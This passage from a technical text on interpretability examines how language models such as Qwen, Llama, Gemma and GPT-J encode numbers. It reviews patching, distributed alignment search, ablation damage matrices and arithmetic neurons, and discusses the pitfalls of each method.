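A model's activations may contain a curve that the model doesn't use for every task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". In layer 13, the activations at the first number lie along a curve, but patching along a single direction u is enough to change which number the model picks. Position along u rises roughly with the logarithm of the number.

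Their results also show that such a patch is easy to score wrongly. Suppose the clean prompt compares 60 with 10 and the corrupted prompt compares 3 with 10. Patching 60 over 3 makes the model answer 3, because the patch changes which position the model selects as the maximum, and the model then copies the number written there. An experimenter who looked only for 60 would wrongly conclude that the patch had failed. Hindupur and colleagues therefore measured *position recovery*, which has the same form as the recovery formula above but compares the logits of 3 and 10.

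Most of the experiments used two-digit numbers with different first digits. Qwen2.5 writes numbers digit by digit, so IIA was calculated for both the first digit and the whole answer.

| Patch | Number that differs | IIA, first digit | IIA, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation at the first number | first | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| Direction u at the first number | first | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Full activation at the second number | second | 0.980 | 0.115 |
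| Top principal component at the second number | second | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| Plane of both number directions | first | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Plane of both number directions | second | 0.948 | 0.940 |

The two scores for the full patch at the second number differ because the tokenizer splits that number into digits and the patch covers only the last one. In one example, the clean prompt compares 71 with 89, the corrupted prompt compares 71 with 52, and the patched model answers 59. The model apparently takes the 5 from the unpatched token and the 9 from the patched one. The principal component carries the number's size but not its last digit, so patching it alone avoids this mixture.

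Hindupur and colleagues traced how the model combines the two numbers. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where it lies along a direction v₁. The second number lies along v₂, and the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. The sum of the two components is a point in a plane, with one coordinate for each number. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of this plane. Some detect that the numbers lie in a certain range, and others compare the numbers within a range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these results to represent which number is larger over the whole range. Freezing the twelve neurons at their unpatched values substantially reduced the effect of patching the plane.

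This is good evidence that Qwen compares numbers using a magnitude line rather than the full curve, but a patch along one direction does not rule out dedicated features. In the perpendicular code, we can multiply each of the hundred number directions by n − 49.5, add them up, and scale the sum to length 1. The dot product of this new direction with a number's vector rises linearly with the number. If later layers compared numbers by reading only this direction, patching it would work as well as a full patch, even though it holds just 1 percent of the variance. The patch shows what later layers read, and they need only a line to compare sizes.

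The result for v₂ is more informative because v₂ is the leading principal component. In the perpendicular code, all components have equal variance, so none would stand out as a direction for magnitude. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered quantities and this task, and note that addition may use the curve.

### Fourier directions and learned subspaces

The same question arises for the circles in a helix, which a model could represent without using. Juan and colleagues compared directions close to the Fourier waves with a subspace trained for its effect on the output. They trained the subspace with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the directions in P by gradient descent until patching them makes the model give the clean answer. In Gemma4-12B-it, patching 22 directions in layer 43 at the last token of the prompt was enough to change the whole answer in 69 to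 86 percent of cases, depending on the task. These patches transfer the answer, unlike the helix patches, which transfer operands.

They then sorted the learned directions by how closely they aligned with the Fourier waves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 most aligned directions recovered about 84 percent of the full subspace's effect. In Gemma, the top 11 recovered 23 percent and the other 11 recovered 7 percent. Most of the effect appeared only when both halves were patched together. Juan and colleagues conclude that a number code can show Fourier geometry even if the model doesn't base its computation on it.

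The 84 percent is weaker support for circles than it seems. The average squared cosine between the 11 directions and the Fourier subspace was 13.1 percent in Llama and 2.6 percent in Gemma, so most of each direction lay outside the Fourier subspace in both models. The Llama subspace also had only 16 dimensions, so its 11 directions made up a larger share of it. Steering directly along the Fourier directions, which avoids both problems, made the intended value the top prediction in 52 percent of cases in Llama and about 5 percent in Gemma, which is close to chance for Gemma. Llama thus appears to use periodic structure in its answers, while Gemma's answers depend on a more distributed code.

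The Gemma results also show why scoring only the next digit can be misleading. Juan and colleagues split the model's 22 dimensions into 9 that the output layer reads when choosing a digit and 13 that it can't read. Patching only the 13 hidden dimensions gave the complete intended answer in just 3 to 6 percent of cases, but when two answers shared their first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping these dimensions left the first digit unchanged and redirected the second in 77.6 percent of cases. The model had already computed the full answer and used the hidden dimensions one step later.

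### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the intended answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit stores x but has no effect on the output, while the second can affect the output but is always zero.

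Suppose we patch 42 into 15 along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The hidden activations change from (15, 0, 15) to (28.5, 13.5, 15), and the output is 2 × 13.5 + 15 = 42. The patch works even though the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output, still holds 15. It works because the patch uses the difference between 42 and 15 in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the dormant second unit.

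Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. Patching along a direction that DAS found in one layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. Patching the whole MLP activation increased that preference by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect of patching along it fell to 13.5 percent, although it should have changed little if the model really used the direction.

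Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the disagreement as being about how often such directions arise in practice. Even in the three-unit network, the distinction between illusory and genuine directions depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues point out that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the illusory direction takes the place of the genuine one. They argue that in real models such a rotation would have to mix different components, which makes the distinction harder to dismiss.

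Number experiments can guard against the illusion by patching the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider it less likely. Their learned direction there had an effect of 140.7 percent, and 127.5 percent remained after the same kind of check. The line-count and helix patches both do this. They also use subspaces fitted to the activations, so no training process searched for a direction that combined a disconnected part with a dormant one.

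### Activations the model never produces

Copying part of an activation can also create a combination that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) shows that this happens with many kinds of intervention. The change can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, or it can activate hidden pathways and give misleading results. Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence by adding a penalty for it when training the patch.

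This problem is hard to avoid with numbers because the most informative patches create unnatural combinations. In the two-circle code, copying the fast circle of 42 into 18 gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any number. The best match is 22, but a model might not treat it as 22. Patching the whole vector avoids this problem at the patched position but can't distinguish the codes.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes an automatic check for unnatural activations. It fits a normal distribution to natural activations with mean μ and covariance Σ, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

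D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)).

By default, it flags activations with D above 2. This check doesn't suit activations on a curve. In the two-circle code, every number has a D of exactly 2, and so does the unnatural mixture of 42 and 18. The centre of the circles has a D of 0, although no number lies there. Even with normally distributed data, about two thirds of natural activations in six dimensions would exceed the threshold. A better check is to measure the distance to the nearest natural activation and compare it with the usual distance between natural activations for the same number.

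A large distance doesn't show that the patch worked through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Grant and colleagues leave open how to classify harmful divergence, and that real networks provide no ground truth for deciding. Agreement between different patches can help. If a helix reconstruction, a swap of averages and a full patch all change the answer in the same way, it is unlikely that each works through a different hidden pathway.

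### Directions trained to have a large effect

In the comparison study, direction u had an IIA of 0.940, while the full activation at the same site had only 0.072. It is tempting to read this as evidence that u isolates the number more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz show why this doesn't follow. Let Δ be the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, and let w give the direction in which the output z rises fastest. For small changes, a patch along a direction d of length 1 changes z by

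(w·d)(d·Δ).

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal w·Δ, the effect of the full patch. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than the full patch only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

In two dimensions, suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The full patch has an effect of 1, and so does a patch along Δ. A patch along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and a patch perpendicular to that direction has an effect of −0.21. The halfway patch has a larger effect because it also moves the activation along the second axis, where the two prompts don't differ, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents the number better.

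DAS usually trains directions to make the clean answer as likely as possible, which rewards this excess. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, its score is typically two to three times that of a full patch. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the full patch's effect, most of the excess disappeared. The high score of u may therefore be partly due to how it was trained.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can find shortcuts, and two of their learned directions went wrong. With 16 training examples, a direction reached an IIA of 1.000 in training but only 0.688 on new examples, so they used 128. At the second number, a learned direction partly encoded which number was larger instead of the number itself, so they used a principal component there. A second training run from a different starting point found almost the same direction as u, with a cosine of 0.99,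 which supports u. The principal component for the second number is stronger evidence because they found it without any training on the model's answers.

A learned number subspace also needs a test on numbers absent from its training data. Juan and colleagues split their training and test data by expression, so an answer such as 52 could appear in both through different sums. This split tests whether the subspace works in new prompts, but not whether 52 shares an encoding with other numbers.

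### Adding a step that crosses a decade

One patch gives different answers depending on whether the network stores numbers as dedicated features, digit features or a curve. It needs no training and uses averages, as the character-count swap does. The experimenter subtracts the centroid of 19 from that of 21, then does the same for 29 and 31, 49 and 51, and so on up to 89 and 91, leaving out 39 and 41. The average of these seven differences represents a step of +2 from a number ending in 9. The experimenter adds it to the activation at "39" in the prompt "39 + 7 =".

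| Code | Number after the patch | Answer to "39 + 7 =" |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per number | 39 | 46 |
| Digit features | 31 | 38 |
| Curve | 41 | 48 |

If each number has its own direction, the step contains small amounts of seven other numbers ending in 1 but none of 41, so 39 remains the strongest. With digit features, the step replaces the units digit 9 with 1. The changes in the tens digit differ from pair to pair and mostly cancel in the average, so the result is 31. On a curve, the short circles turn to the position for 1 while the slow circle stays close to 39, so the result is 41, the nearest number ending in 1. A straight line for magnitude also moves up by 2, to 41. Digit circles such as those of Levy and Geva give 31, so this patch also distinguishes them from a curve.

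As a control, the experimenter adds the average step from numbers ending in 3 to numbers ending in 5, again leaving out the pair being tested. Adding this step to 33 should give 35 whether the network uses the digit code or the curve. If the control fails, the step is probably too noisy or the layer is wrong, and a failure at the decade boundary would mean little.

In related work on Gemma, Juan and colleagues used only text additions to fit a single rotation that moves the activation for each answer to that of the next number. In the other conditions, the rotation gave the correct next number in 65 to 70 percent of held-out cases. A digit code could also produce this result, because adding 1 changes only the units digit nine times out of ten. Separately scoring steps that change the tens digit, such as 39 to 40, would better test whether the rotation follows a curve.

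## Ablating directions and reading the interference

Ablation removes a number from an activation, whereas steering and patching insert one. The damage to other numbers depends on how much they share the removed number's direction.

### The damage matrix

For each number n from 10 to 99, the experimenter removes the direction of n at the first operand's token and runs additions with each number m from 10 to 99 as the first operand. Entry D(n, m) of the *damage matrix* records how much performance on m drops, so row 42 shows which numbers depend on 42's direction. With 20 different second operands for each m, the matrix requires 90 × 90 × 20 = 162,000 short runs, plus 1,800 runs without ablation for comparison.

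The direction of n is its centroid minus the mean of all the centroids, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the mean removes the large part that number activations have in common. If this part were left in and were as long as the part that differs between numbers, two centroids would have a cosine of 0.5 even in the perpendicular code, and ablating the direction of one would remove a quarter of the squared length of every other. The matrix would then show damage for every pair of numbers, even though the parts specific to each number are perpendicular.

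### Four patterns

The diagonal entries should be large under every account, because removing 42's direction removes 42, so they only confirm that the ablation works. The off-diagonal entries distinguish the accounts.

The matrix is diagonal if the number features are perpendicular. Random overlap between the features adds off-diagonal entries that don't follow numerical order, so ablating the direction for 42 may harm the network's handling of 87 more than its handling of 43.

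Digit features produce *stripes*. Ablating the direction for 42 also harms performance on the other forties and the other numbers ending in 2, so the interference matrix has square blocks along the diagonal and lines parallel to it every ten places.

A curve produces a *band around the diagonal with ringing*. The damage falls with distance and then rises again because the loss follows the squared cosine, so ablating a direction also damages numbers that point the opposite way. A curve that includes a circle of period 10 also produces lines every ten places, so these lines alone aren't evidence of digit features.

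The entries next to the diagonal are the most useful because a band continues across the boundaries between decades, while digit blocks stop there. The table gives the share of squared length that a number loses in the artificial codes and in Levy and Geva's digit circles.

| Code | 49 loses when 48's direction is removed | 50 loses when 49's direction is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0 | 0 |
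| Superposed | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Digit features | 0.25 | 0 |
| Digit circles | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Two circles for the value | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The range from 10 to 99 has 162 entries for neighbours within a decade and 16 for neighbours in different decades. Averaging each group makes the comparison less noisy.

A band in the interference matrix rules out unrelated directions, but it can't be used to distinguish a curve from one feature per number, because a network that has to pack those features close together can also arrange them in order.

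The wrong answers can be far from the right one. In the two-circle code, removing 42's direction from 43 leaves a vector that scores 0.18 for 43 but 0.35 for both 45 and 55. Counting only off-by-one errors would miss this damage.

### Choosing what to remove

Instead of setting the component along a direction v to zero, the experimenter can use mean ablation, which sets it to the average over all numbers:

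h′ = h − (h·v)v + (μ·v)v,

where μ is the average activation. If the average component is far from zero, zero ablation gives every number a value that the model rarely encounters, which can cause damage unrelated to the missing number. Mean ablation is therefore the safer choice here.

The experimenter can also remove only the part of 42's direction that other numbers don't share. They fit a subspace to the other numbers' centroids and remove the part of 42's direction that lies outside it. If 42 has its own perpendicular direction, nearly all of that direction lies outside the subspace, and removing the outside part harms the network's performance only on 42. If the numbers lie on a curve, the outside part is mostly noise, and removing it should do nothing. This test can't distinguish a curve from superposed features that fill the same few dimensions.

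*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a similar split in a patching experiment on how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. In instruction-tuned models, patches based on individual questions transferred between 13 and 87 percent of this influence. The part of each patch that was specific to its question, outside a direction fitted to other subject areas, transferred at most 16 percent.

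**Random controls.** As with patching, a direction drawn at random from the whole activation space is too weak a control. A fair control direction has as much variance between numbers as the number's own direction. In the perpendicular and two-circle codes, removing such a control does as much total damage as removing 42's direction. In the perpendicular code, removing 42's direction mainly damages 42, while removing the control damages all numbers. In the two-circle code, both cause widespread damage, but only the damage from number directions lines up with the diagonal.

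Controls for ablation are hard to match, as an experiment in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) shows. Huang and Liu asked Qwen3 models to choose a number from a range and looked for neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, that affect the choice. When Qwen3-4B chose between 1 and 40, setting one neuron to zero raised the share of replies of 17 from 2 to 77 percent. Zeroing any one of 100 control neurons, whose output weight vectors had the same length, raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.003. But zeroing a neuron removes its output weights multiplied by its activation, so matching the length of the weights doesn't guarantee that each ablation removes the same amount.

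In a separate test, Huang and Liu changed the chosen neuron's activation by fixed amounts and compared it with a control neuron, matched on the size of the resulting change. On the prompts they had used in choosing the neuron, it shifted the log odds of 17 against 23 by 0.64 on average, compared with 0.06 for the control. The control often shifted them in the predicted direction too. The rise in replies of 17 also shows that entries in a damage matrix can be negative, because removing one component can favour another number.

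Later layers can write a removed direction back into the residual stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a direction found in layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. The number of responses the study classed as derailed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, whereas removing a random direction left 19.

Removing a number's direction at every position would also create a false result. The answer to "35 + 7 =" is 42, so removing 42's direction at the last token could harm the answer even if the operand 35 were intact. The experimenter should remove the direction only at the operand's token, from the chosen layer onwards, and recompute it for each layer in case it changes.

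The removal also has to start before attention copies the number elsewhere, which in GPT-J mostly happens in layers 9 to 14. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, removing the shared direction at every position left at most 15 percent of the influence between answers in instruction-tuned models. Removing it only at the answer token, in a single layer, left 16 to 88 percent, because attention had already copied part of the information to later positions.

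### Removing the line-count and helix subspaces

The best-known ablations of number geometry remove a whole subspace at once. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the leading principal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count centroids in one early layer. They compared the resulting increase in prediction loss with the increase from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The increase was large only where the next token was a line break. Removing the subspace for the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

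This selectivity is good evidence that the model uses the subspace for line breaking. If the ablation had caused general damage, predictions of ordinary words would have worsened too. The result is weaker evidence of how the model separates one count from another, because Gurnee and colleagues broke down the loss by the kind of next token and not by the count.

Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix dimensions from GPT-J's activations at the first operand. Performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the layer's whole activation, so addition seems to depend on something in those dimensions.

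Ablating the helix's eight useful dimensions would remove all of the variance if the numbers lie on a helix, but only about 8 percent if each number has its own perpendicular direction. If each digit place has ten perpendicular directions, the ablation would remove 8 of 18 equal shares, or 44 percent.

The result therefore counts strongly against perpendicular number features. It is weaker evidence against digit features, because losing 44 percent of the variance might alone make addition fail. Removing eight other dimensions with equal variance would help show how much the choice of dimensions matters.

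Both experiments remove a space that all the numbers share and measure the overall effect on a task, so neither tests individual numbers. If Claude had 150 separate count features crowded into six dimensions, removing those dimensions would erase all 150, just as it would erase a curve. Building a damage matrix requires ablating each number separately and scoring each of the others after every ablation.

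A search of arXiv found no damage matrix of this kind for numbers, but there are close equivalents for languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes removing feature directions associated with one language and measuring the change in loss on texts in different languages. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing two features per layer for Polish or Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B mainly increased the loss for that language. The evaluation used 100 texts per language that were not used to choose the features.

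The candidate features in these studies were chosen because they seemed specific to one language, which makes a strong diagonal more likely. The same bias would affect a matrix built from autoencoder latents that each respond to only one number, such as 42. Centroids avoid this bias because every number has one, whether or not its direction is specific to that number.

### Ablating neurons in arithmetic

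Several studies that build on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) have removed neurons instead of directions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One example neuron most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05", followed by 948 and 891. The paper labels it as a neuron for both the exact result 5 and results from 4 to 6. A neuron that seems dedicated to 5 may therefore also affect numbers with no obvious connection to 5.

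In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons that Llama 3 models use for the same calculation whether it is written in symbols, Python code or a word problem. They replaced these neurons' activations with averages from separate prompts, and performance fell rapidly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

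They also classified the neurons that all three formats shared. The table gives the counts for addition in Llama 3 8B. One neuron can have several labels.

| Pattern in the result | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern | 808 | 800 | 758 |
| Remainder after division | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| Range of values | 387 | 389 | 411 |
| One exact value | 22 | 28 | 32 |

Few of these neurons appear to be dedicated to a single number. Their labels describe which results they respond to or promote, but Naganna and colleagues didn't measure which results suffered when they removed each neuron. If the damage matched the labels exactly, most rows of a neuron-based damage matrix would contain stripes or broad ranges. The network could still have a dedicated feature for a number, spread over many neurons that each respond to other numbers too.

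In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran ablations that reveal more about the structure of the damage. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons, that write into a subspace containing the answer to an addition.

| Change in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| All other neurons set to zero | 86.4% |
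| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24.1% |
| Signs of the 28 neurons reversed | 3.0% |

The neurons respond to the sum in waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and neurons with the same period write to the same plane. Reversing a wave does more harm than removing it, probably because a reversed neuron supports the wrong answers.

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is even or odd. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero in questions about months, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. This result fits a code in which each period contributes part of the position. It is hard to explain if each sum has its own feature, since the two neurons affect even and odd sums throughout the range.

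When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons, most of the additional errors occurred on problems where both operands were large. An overall accuracy score would not have shown this pattern. They suggest it arose because their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence for digit stripes by swapping neurons' activations between prompts. They identified groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they copied the units group's activations from a sum with the answer 773 into a sum with the answer 578, and the model answered 573.

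In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group made the intended answer the model's top prediction in 51 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for the tens group and 68.5 percent for the hundreds group. These results support the idea that the model processes the answer's digits separately, but the groups were large, and about 60 percent of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of them. The main experiments also excluded sums with a carry, where the units affect the tens, so they didn't test the decade boundaries where digit features and a curve differ most.

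The closest published result to one row of a damage matrix comes from Huang and Liu. They changed the activation of one neuron in Qwen3-4B and recorded the change in the log probability of every number from 1 to 30. The pattern was similar across 18 prompt wordings, and for 16 of them it correlated at 0.96 or higher with the median pattern from the other 17.

Numbers beginning with 2 lost probability relative to those beginning with 1 in all 18 wordings. Some grouping by first digit is unsurprising because Qwen3 writes numbers digit by digit, but it accounted for only part of the effect. Using the full pattern from the other prompts reduced the error in predicting the new probabilities by 89 percent, compared with 38.5 percent from adjusting only the first digits. The experiment concerns how a model chooses a number to write, not how it stores one from the prompt, so it doesn't show what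 a full matrix would look like.

### What hides interference

Softmax converts a model's scores into probabilities or attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so a small difference between scores becomes a large ratio. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the scores of the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width, and they explain that softmax makes the model robust to this ringing.

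The digit code shows how this affects a damage matrix. Suppose a model multiplies each number's score by 20 to get a logit. For 43, the correct logit is 20 and the highest logits for wrong numbers are 10, so 43 has a probability of 99.9 percent. Removing 42's direction lowers the correct logit to 15, while numbers ending in 3 stay at 10. This halves the margin from 10 to 5, but 43 still has a probability of 94 percent.

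A matrix of accuracies would show no damage to 43 and no stripes. The experimenter should therefore measure the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong numbers. Accuracy is still a useful second measure, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average but didn't improve accuracy.

A later layer may reconstruct what the ablation removed, using information that remains elsewhere in the activation or at other positions. Interference would then look weaker in the output than it was at the ablation site. Later layers can also increase the damage.

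Huang and Liu measured how much later layers can change an effect. In one prompt, two changes to attention outputs had similar immediate effects, but their final effects on the log odds of the next digit differed by 0.119. Holding the outputs of later MLPs fixed reduced the difference to 0.0025. They then screened twelve new wordings. Only one qualified for the same test, and it showed a similar reduction.

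Holding MLP outputs fixed at their values from the unablated run is difficult to use in an addition experiment, because the MLPs at the last token help compute the sum and their fixed outputs could restore the correct answer. Measuring the damage at several layers suits this experiment better. If a probe can't read 43 just after the ablation but can a few layers later, the model has repaired some of the damage.

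**Other features in the same subspace.** A subspace fitted to numbers may also contain unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues, discussing their own ablation, warn against assuming that a subspace found by principal component analysis is dedicated to the features used to find it. They consider the assumption more reasonable for character counts because nearly every token has a count, so the subspace is in constant use and has less room for other features.

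Most tokens aren't written numbers, so a model could use the directions that represent numbers for something else in ordinary text. Removing one of these directions at every token could damage those other uses. Removing it only at number tokens avoids most of that damage, but features such as "this is a year" can still overlap with particular numbers.

Related tasks can also share number directions because they use the same addition. Zeroing the 28 addition neurons reduced Llama's accuracy on questions about months from 81 to 37 percent, and on weekdays from 92 to 41 percent. Feucht and colleagues show that the model answers such questions by first adding ordinary numbers. Damage outside arithmetic therefore doesn't always mean the ablation removed an unrelated feature.

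### Telling interference from general damage

An ablation can lower all logits without making numbers harder to distinguish. In one task in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the model must choose the right name. Removing eight directions lowered the logit of the right answer by 0.44 and that of the wrong answer by 0.45. Measuring only the right answer's logit would suggest substantial damage, but the margin between the two barely changed.

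The size of the removed part is also a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. In the same study, the eight directions made up at most 1 percent of the activation's length, yet removing them reduced accuracy much more for subject–verb agreement than for choosing a larger number.

Even with margins, some directions may harm every number, and some numbers may be fragile whatever the experimenter removes. GPT-J, for example, is worse at adding large numbers. The experimenter can correct for both by calculating

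E(n, m) = D(n, m) − D(n, ·) − D(·, m) + D(·, ·),

where a dot stands for an average over that index. The averages should leave out the diagonal, whose large values would distort them. In E, a direction that harms all numbers equally no longer stands out, and neither does a number that every ablation harms. The remaining pattern depends on the particular pair.

The experimenter next averages E over pairs that share a tens digit, pairs that share a units digit, and pairs at each numerical distance. As a baseline, the experimenter repeats the analysis with matched random directions, which are assigned to rows at random because they belong to no number. Any stripes or bands in the baseline averages must come from the method or from chance.

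Symmetry is another check. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so if removing the direction for 42 harms performance on 87, removing the direction for 87 should harm performance on 42 by a similar amount. Noise would rarely produce this agreement across thousands of pairs. Asymmetry is harder to interpret, because later layers may depend more on some number directions than on others.

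The experiment also needs a baseline for the model's ordinary mistakes. Without any ablation, 45.7 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low and 27.9 percent are exactly 10 too high. An ablation that only adds noise could therefore produce more errors of 10, which an experimenter might mistake for damage to a tens-digit feature. Errors of 10 are evidence of interference between numbers only if removing a number's direction causes more of them than removing a random direction with the same variance, and they occur mainly for the numbers that the overlap predicts.
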